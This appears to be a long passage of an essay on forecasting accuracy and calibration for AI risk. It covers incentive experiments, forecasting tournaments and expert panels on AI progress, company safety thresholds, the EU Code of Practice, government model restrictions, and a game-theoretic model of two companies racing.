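People held accountable for outcomes forecast best, and their lead over those held accountable for process grew during the year. The difference between individuals was about 0.02, much smaller than the difference between group averages. People held accountable for process wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers who changed their forecasts after reading an explanation became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer was in. For an organization that wants reasons as well as numbers, judging people on both outcomes and process looks like a good compromise, because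 individuals in the mixed group were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes alone.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because the two groups also received different feedback. The outcome group saw its accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned what had happened but got its Brier scores only at the end. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from better feedback.

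The project also compared forecasters who were accountable for outcomes with forecasters who weren't accountable at all, and they scored 0.28 and 0.41, respectively. But the unaccountable forecasters had no training or feedback, and the researchers say the two groups were not well matched. To see how much of the gap came from training, they compared trained and untrained forecasters who were all accountable for outcomes. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.28 and 0.27, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Training may still have improved individuals' calibration, which averaging can hide. But these results give an organization that has to choose little reason to pay for training before it starts scoring its forecasts.

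### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers is a more direct test of whether they say what they believe. Americans give more positive answers about the economy when their own party holds the presidency. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) offered some of them money for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank. At least part of the gap was therefore in what people reported rather than in what they believed.

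Paying for accuracy achieves less when people sincerely believe their wrong answers. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2022) paid some participants in a German survey for accuracy. Payment didn't improve estimates of average earnings, but it did improve estimates of school spending, apparently because people looked up the answer. Both results fit the model, in which a larger *a* brings the report closer to the forecaster's belief but doesn't change the belief unless it also leads the forecaster to find out more.

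Forecasters competing for rank do best by stating probabilities that are too extreme, as Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in a theoretical paper summarised by LeCompte. Suppose ten colleagues all believe an event is 70% likely, and the most accurate wins a prize. If they all say 70%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them says 71%, she wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Her colleagues can work this out too, so the forecasts spread towards the extremes. A company that gives a bonus to its best forecaster of the year therefore encourages overconfidence, and would do better to pay everyone according to their own score.

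### When better information is enough

Incentives can't explain all bad forecasts, because some of the people behind official forecasts misjudge how much they know. The security officials in Friedman's survey had professional reasons to be good at the judgments it asked for and nobody to please with their answers, yet they were badly overconfident. A short warning helped, even though it didn't change what they stood to gain.

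Politicians also sometimes act on information without being rewarded for it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them. Telling a random selection of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points.

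The experiment with mayors is the kind of evidence the case for training needs, because it shows a change in belief leading to a change in policy. But a reminder letter is cheap, brings in revenue and offends few people, so the mayors already had every reason to send one once they knew it worked. Telling an executive that a launch should wait, when her pay depends on the launch, is a much harder test. The experiment also gave mayors a research finding, which is simpler to act on than a probability.

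### What accuracy rewards don't reach

A reward for accuracy works only if someone can score the forecast while the forecaster still cares. If there is an even chance the analyst will have changed jobs before the outcome is known, the score counts half as much to her. In the model, this lowers a from 1 to 0.5 and doubles her shading from 20 points to 40. A company can shorten the wait by asking about early signs, such as whether testers find a serious flaw within 30 days, but then it learns about those signs rather than the harm it is worried about.

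The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 2% chance of a disaster and her manager would rather hear zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, saying zero loses her 0.0004 in expected accuracy and gains her 0.008 in approval, twenty times as much. The company would have to multiply the weight on accuracy by 20 to get her to report even 1%. The logarithmic score would give her an infinite penalty if she said zero and the disaster happened. But she can avoid that by saying 0.1%, and 98 times out of 100 there will be no disaster to count against her forecast. Reducing b is more practical for risks like these, for example by having her report to someone who doesn't gain from the release.

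Scoring can even cause harm when forecasters influence the outcome. Frankel notes that budget officials may forecast a smaller deficit than they expect, to give departments an ambitious goal. A penalty for inaccuracy would discourage that. A project manager whose bonus depends on predicting her own completion date can name a distant one and slow down to meet it. If an AI company pays its internal testers for correctly predicting whether they will break a model's safeguards, they can predict failure and then not try very hard. The company could instead pay the testers for the flaws they find and get the forecast from people who take no part in the testing.

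## How far calibration carries over to questions about AI

Forecasters with excellent records and strong reasons to be honest have misjudged AI, mostly by expecting it to improve more slowly than it did. A good general record can hide such an error. In the study of a million forecasts that EconoTimes described, the crowd was well calibrated overall but biased on some important subjects. An organization that trains its staff on general knowledge, or hires people with good records on elections and wars, therefore needs separate evidence of how well they judge questions about AI.

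### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

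By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its review of the results, the institute lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
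| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both the superforecasters and the experts, especially the superforecasters. But across all 38 questions they were about equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters' scepticism helped them on other questions. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. A rule such as "expect technology to move faster than you think" would have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the climate forecasts.

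Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule.

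### Disagreement about catastrophe

Experts and superforecasters were much further apart on the worst outcomes. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 9%, to a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The figures for human extinction from any cause were 6% and 1%. Longterm Wiki gives median estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

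The people who did best on the short-run questions disagreed about the long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk, so the accuracy scores give almost no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

The institute had also tried to settle the disagreement by argument. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the others at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on this, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. The organizers then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might bring the two sides together. The best one they found would, in expectation, close only about one of the 25 percentage points between them.

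The two groups agreed more than these figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and forecasts of AI progress are directly relevant to that.

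A newer survey shows how a wrong forecast of AI progress can lead to a wrong estimate of risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring speeds in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 6%. Two people who agree on the risk in each scenario can therefore differ by about a factor of two in their overall estimates because one of them follows AI research more closely.

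### A standing panel of experts

The survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the institute started in June 2025 to track forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the plan for monthly surveys. The panel had 339 experts when the institute presented it that November: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

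The early results again show that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer on the panel, compared forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) with the institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
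|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Mostly below 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | On average well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
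| Share of work in the US done with AI's help | Mostly about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems and measures each task by how long it would take a human expert. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the forecasters expected it to double in eight months. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, more than double the earlier record.

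Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions. Todd reports that an AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that more than a thousand published AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, had given a median date of about 2054 for such a result. He himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

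The institute's chief executive has said that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate progress in capabilities, with some exceptions, and that the evidence on adoption and social effects is less clear. The results so far fit that fairly well. Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, but their error on the use of AI at work was small, and Todd's own higher forecasts for later years could still turn out right or too high. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by now. A government guided by the panel's forecasts would have been unprepared for AI's abilities in mathematics but about right on unemployment.

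Some of the panel's figures can't be scored as probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the survey had asked what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030. An expert who expected 23% of colleagues to choose it would have written 23% whether certain or tentative about that estimate. The institute corrected the wording, but anyone who used the original version to check the experts' calibration would have been scoring a probability the experts never stated.

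### Surveys of people who follow AI closely

AI Digest, which explains AI developments, surveyed a very different group at the start of 2025. It recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and the last column shows how often the ranges did.

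| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
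| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

Respondents gave 906 ranges, and about 77% contained the answer, close to the intended 80%. Among the finance chiefs whom Ben-David and colleagues surveyed, only 36% of ranges with the same 80% target contained the answer. The comparison slightly favors the AI group because giving a range was optional, so people who felt unsure of the format could skip it.

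The errors went in both directions. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores, and they overestimated public concern threefold. On Cybench, some forecast lower published scores than the trend implied because they thought companies would withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. The largest miss was on revenue, which even people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade underestimated. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold.

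Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, no better than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but these ratings matter more for safety than most benchmark scores. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

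The survey now runs yearly. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Most of the outcomes won't be known until after the year ends.

### Many questions, few independent answers

Scores on all those AI benchmarks rose partly because companies trained better models, and a better model usually does better at mathematics, programming and hacking. A forecaster who underestimates the general pace will therefore be wrong on many questions at once, and one who guesses it correctly will look skilled on all of them. Kadane and Lichtenstein's warning about ten questions that depend on one election applies to nearly all questions about AI progress.

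If *n* outcomes all have the same correlation *r* with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Fifty AI questions with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. An organization that needs dozens of independent forecasts to detect even a large calibration error will not get them from such questions.

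The 0.3 correlation is an assumption. At 0.1, the 50 questions would be worth 8.5 independent ones, which is still few. Correlation also makes the 906 ranges in the AI Digest survey weaker evidence than they seem. They concern seven outcomes, five of them benchmarks, and a somewhat faster or slower year would have made many of the ranges wrong together. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* calls correlated questions an unsolved problem in judging forecasters and proposes giving less weight to questions that overlap. An organization could also include questions that depend less on the general pace of AI progress, such as questions about public opinion or whether a particular law passes, but it would then learn less about how well its staff forecast capabilities.

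Questions about AI also take a long time to settle. Nearly three years after the 2022 tournament, fewer than a quarter of its questions had been settled, and the next large group is due in 2030. Metaculus ran an earlier set of 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023.

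Other questions end in near misses. LEAP asked experts when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. That is a fair reading of the question, but a forecaster who had said 2026 for the right reasons would have received no credit.

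### Rare harms

An organization may go years without informative feedback about the risk of serious accidents. Suppose an AI company has released 50 models without a disaster. If the risk was 1% per release and the releases were independent, the chance of this record was 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. If the risk was 3%, the chance was 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should still think there is about a one in four chance that the risk is 3%. If the company's policy is to release a model only when the risk is below 2%, it can't tell from this record whether it should have released any of them.

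Forecasts of extinction from AI can barely be tested against outcomes. Suppose someone thinks the tournament experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives to 2100, that person's confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise only from 50% to 50.7%.

Forecasters may learn more from questions about smaller disasters. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both thought that if such an event ever happens, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035. But because this is a single event, its outcome could show that people who gave it 2% were probably wrong, but would be very weak evidence about whether 62% or 70% was the better estimate.

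### What more caution would have done

Short calibration courses mostly teach people to be less certain, which would have helped on the tournament's AI questions. If the four outcomes count as yes/no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities give a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Friedman's two-minute warning moved security officials' estimates an average of five percentage points towards 50%. The same shift would have improved the superforecasters' score to 0.73. That is a useful gain from two minutes of reading, but someone who knew nothing about AI could have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

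Caution helps less with forecasts of quantities. Trained forecasters give wider ranges, which would have included the 2025 revenue figure more often. But widening a range equally on both sides does not change its median, so the panel's median for the length of tasks AI could complete would still have been about three and a half hours. A planner who read only the median would have been just as unprepared. These forecasters' main fault was erring in one direction, and people do not learn which way they err from general lessons about confidence.

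"Be less certain" can also mean two opposite things when someone warns of an unusual danger. Suppose an analyst at the AI company has seen worrying tests and correctly gives a new model a 25% chance of being dangerous, while only 5% of past models were. The company delays a release whenever the chance is above 20%. If she becomes less certain by moving towards 50%, she might say 30%, and the company still delays. But if she distrusts her evidence and moves halfway back to the usual rate, she says 15% and the company releases the model. A premortem could easily have the second effect. If she is asked to assume that she is wrong and explain why, she will think of the earlier models that turned out to be safe.

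Starting from base rates is bad advice for someone who has correctly noticed that things are changing, though it is good advice on most subjects and worked for much of the 2022 tournament, where predicting no change was hard to beat. A forecaster who had given AI a 60% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal in 2022 would have looked badly overconfident to nearly everyone else in the tournament, and a conscientious trainer might have persuaded her to lower her estimate.

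An organization could correct for direction instead, for example by assuming that AI will reach each milestone earlier than its staff expect. The evidence for this is fairly strong for benchmarks between 2022 and 2026, but it may come from only a handful of independent surprises. Forecasters have also begun to make the correction themselves. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. An organization that still adjusts superforecasters' figures for the pessimism of 2022 may be correcting them twice.

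### Knowledge of AI or general skill?

Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, which suggests knowing the subject helps. The type of expertise seems to matter less. *Introducing LEAP* compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the same questions, and found significant differences in only 7.8% of comparisons, not much more than the 5% that chance would produce. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of questions. When the two groups differed, the superforecasters nearly always expected less progress.

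Close attention to recent results may matter more than professional standing. At the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. In August 2025, with more information available, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was still more optimistic than most of LEAP's panel, a more senior and distinguished group. The difference is large, but the comparison is rough because the two surveys may have defined the score slightly differently.

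Within that group, general views about AI's future did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. People who expected machines to match human workers by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could be due to chance. Two people with relevant practice ranked near the top. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of 421, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came fourteenth. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their results suggest that an organization can look for both qualities in one person.

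Todd ranks groups of forecasters by how far off they were over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so this ranking favours people who thought as he did, but he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

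*AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress published in 2025, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same organization, reported that AI's ability to program had improved faster over the previous few months than the organization had expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecasts, and the result depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% for the original assessment. Still, a reader who assumed that everything in the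 scenario would take 50% longer would have done better than one who relied on the superforecasters of 2022.

The boldest forecasters are not necessarily the most skilled. Suppose AI was equally likely to progress quickly or slowly, and that one forecaster always predicts fast progress and another always predicts slow progress. After a few years, one will have an outstanding record on dozens of questions and the other a terrible one, though neither will have shown any skill. Over the last four years, people who expected fast progress have done well. Only a period in which progress slows, or speeds up in some areas but not others, could show which of them would notice the change.

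Better evidence of skill comes from how people explain their mistakes. Todd traces his to two errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors. A quiz about city populations would not have taught him about either. In Stone and Opel's experiment, feedback improved calibration and information about the subject improved resolution, which also suggests that someone forecasting AI needs charts of past progress at least as much as a calibration course.

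Even forecasters who know the subject well can misjudge AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made with good knowledge of the METR trend. At the start of 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about five hours roughly half the time, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster allowed for a recent acceleration and predicted 24 hours, but decided within about a month that this was too low.

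The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to identify LEAP's best AI forecasters so that decision-makers will know whom to trust. For the reasons above, its first list will probably include many people who rank highly mainly because they expected fast progress. A company using the list could ask for each person's record on questions where AI did less than expected, such as SWE-bench in 2025, before giving anyone's estimate extra weight.

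## Where forecasts enter AI governance decisions

People who decide on safeguards, restrictions and delays for AI models rarely publish the probabilities their decisions depend on. A more accurate estimate helps them only if it crosses a threshold at which they would act and if competition and the law leave them free to do so.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for rating the company's models in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires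 safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but doesn't specify an acceptable probability, so readers can't tell whether a 1% chance would be acceptable.

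Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses descriptions to set its thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

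Thresholds based on a model's abilities have an advantage because testers can observe what the model does, while nobody can check whether an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe was right. But someone still has to judge what the tests missed and what attackers will manage to do with the model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a forecast. A model can cross it if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. The policy doesn't specify how likely this must be for the company to "expect" it. If the standard is "more likely than not", a researcher who says 40% and one who says 60% will reach opposite conclusions, so a modest correction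 to an estimate could change the result. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to define.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. Each report must review changes in safeguards, missed goals and some earlier decisions to use models internally. It doesn't have to score earlier estimates, but this requirement would be easy to add. Each report could give probabilities for ten events that might happen before the next report, such as outsiders getting round a named safeguard, and the next report could give the results. That would produce 20 to 40 scored forecasts a year, enough to reveal a large bias within a few years.

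### How OpenAI decided about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Three days later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had released Astra with a warning about those abilities.

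The August announcement gave no probability. The phrase "cannot rule out" suggests that OpenAI acts on a fairly low one, but doesn't specify how low. Suppose the company adds safeguards whenever the estimated probability is above 5%. An evaluator who says 10% when the evidence supports 40% does no damage, because the company adds the safeguards anyway. But an estimate of 3% when the evidence supports 10% does a lot of damage, because the company then leaves them out. Under a rule like this, accuracy matters most at low probabilities, where organizations have the fewest results to learn from.

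The wording also lets whoever writes the assessment set the threshold. Two evaluators could both put the chance at 4%, yet one could report that they "cannot rule out" the ability and the other that they consider it "unlikely". If OpenAI specified which probability counts as ruled out, evaluators could no longer set the threshold through their choice of words.

Astra would also have made a good entry in a prediction log. On 7 August, OpenAI's staff could have recorded how likely they thought it was that further tests would confirm the Critical rating by 1 September. They would have had an answer in 25 days, which is rare for questions about AI risk. It would be better for an outside tester to settle the question, because otherwise OpenAI would be judging its own forecast.

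OpenAI could act on its assessment, but its leaders didn't have to. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

### Estimates in the EU Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced AI models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

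The Code comes closer to requiring forecasts than the companies' own frameworks do. A company that signs must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a full probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. It may also draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies.

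Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they don't have to use numbers. The Code's examples include a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros, but also "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, or a single word such as "moderate". A company can therefore comply with an estimate that is too vague to score for accuracy.

A less conspicuous clause gives companies a reason to keep records. Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a company has made 40 forecasts that a safeguard had a 90% chance of holding for 30 days, and only 30 of the safeguards held, so 25% failed instead of the expected 10%. If the 90% estimates were right and the outcomes independent, a record that poor would occur only about once in 200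 times. If the company accepts at most a 20% chance of failure, it would normally release its next model on a 10% estimate. Given its record, it should treat that 10% as about 25% and add safeguards before release.

Without the log, the company would have no basis for this part of the margin. A regulator who asked every signatory for the record behind its margin would create more demand for scored forecasts than a general recommendation to train staff would. The clause will help much less with catastrophes, because no company has a track record of assessing events that haven't happened.

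The Code also allows a company to go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the company must restrict or withhold the model. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must describe and justify to the EU's AI Office. A more accurate risk estimate is therefore most likely to change the decision if the company set its limit before it saw the results.

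### When a government restricts a model

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an analysis under which the result is a licensing system in practice.

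Outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the government estimated a probability before the June action, or what probability would have been enough. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The department clearly had the power to act, though. A company whose staff estimate its risks perfectly will still have to withdraw its model if officials disagree, so the officials' calibration matters more here.

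The cost-loss model can help identify which of the officials' errors would matter. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model available means a loss of 100, a three-week suspension means a loss of 3, and a permanent ban means a loss of 20. Suppose also that three weeks of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous. The officials should suspend the model if the chance of danger is above 3%, but a ban makes sense only above 20%. An official who says 10% when the evidence supports 32% would wrongly reject the ban but would still order the suspension. Because the loss from a short suspension is small, the officials can make the right first decision with a rough estimate and improve the estimate afterwards.

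Real tests are rarely conclusive within three weeks, so the officials need a second estimate before they restore access to the model. They may also feel pressure from a company that is losing customers every day and from critics who would blame them for an attack. If they wrote down before the tests began what result would justify restoring access, they would find it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result.

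The 30 days of early access could also help officials build a record of how accurate their forecasts are. Government testers could state how likely outsiders were to defeat a model's safeguards within a month of its release, and learn a month or two later whether outsiders had succeeded. They would not find out for models that the government held back, which are probably the ones they were most worried about. The record would therefore mostly show how well they judge models that looked safe enough to release.

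### A two-company game

Suppose two AI companies each have to choose whether to race ahead or hold back. Their profits add up to 100. They get 50 each if they make the same choice, but a company that races alone takes 30 from its rival, which leaves 80 and 20. A disaster would cost each of them 200. Its probability is p if both race, 0.6p if only one does, and 0.2p if both hold back. On average each company then gets:

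| | The other races | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 − 200p | 80 − 120p |
| Hold back | 20 − 120p | 50 − 40p |

Holding back costs a company 30 whatever its rival does. It also lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.4p, which is worth 80p to the company. Racing therefore pays as long as 80p is less than 30, or:

p < 30 / 80 = 37.5%

Yet at any p above zero, both companies would do better if they held back, because they would earn the same profits as when both race, with a fifth of the risk. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

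| Chance of disaster if both race | Both race | Both hold back | Lone racer | Its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 74 | 14 |
| 20% | 10 | 42 | 56 | −4 |
| 40% | −30 | 34 | 32 | −28 |

Suppose both companies believe the chance is 5%, and calibration training or better evidence corrects this to 20%. They learn that the race is four times as dangerous as they thought, but both keep racing. If the correction is from 20% to 40%, each company does slightly better by holding back, whatever the other does, and both end up with 34 instead of −30.

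The correction does much less if it reaches only one company. If the chance of disaster is really 40% but the second company still believes it is 20%, the first holds back and gets −28, hardly better than the −30 it would have got by racing, while the second races and gets 32. The first company's restraint still lowers the chance of disaster from 40% to 24%, but nearly all of the financial benefit goes to its rival, so a company might reasonably pay to train its competitor's staff.

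A penalty for racing changes which corrections affect companies' decisions. If the government fines each company 20 for racing, a company gains only 10 by racing, and the threshold falls from 37.5% to 12.5%. Correcting the companies' risk estimates from 5% to 20%, which changed nothing before, now makes both hold back. Training and incentives can therefore work together, since neither the fine nor the corrected estimates would be enough to stop the companies from racing.

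Companies that face the same choice repeatedly could also agree to hold back without a fine, if each would respond to cheating by racing from then on. At 5%, a cheater gains 26 once and loses 8 in every later round, so it comes out ahead unless at least four more rounds follow. At 20%, it gains 14 once and loses 32 in every later round, so one more round is enough to deter cheating. A more accurate estimate could therefore make such an agreement hold, even though it wouldn't change a one-time choice. But the companies would need to see whether their rival was cheating, and to expect that a disaster wouldn't end them both.

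The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on them. With many competitors, one company's restraint does less to reduce the total risk. If holding back lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.1p, it would be worth at most 20 to the company, less than the 30 it would give up. A company that cared only about its own payoff would then never hold back alone, however high or well calibrated its estimate of p. The game also counts only the companies' own losses. If people outside the companies would suffer most of the harm, society has reason to want restraint at probabilities too low to make the companies hold back.

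### The 2026 proposals to slow down

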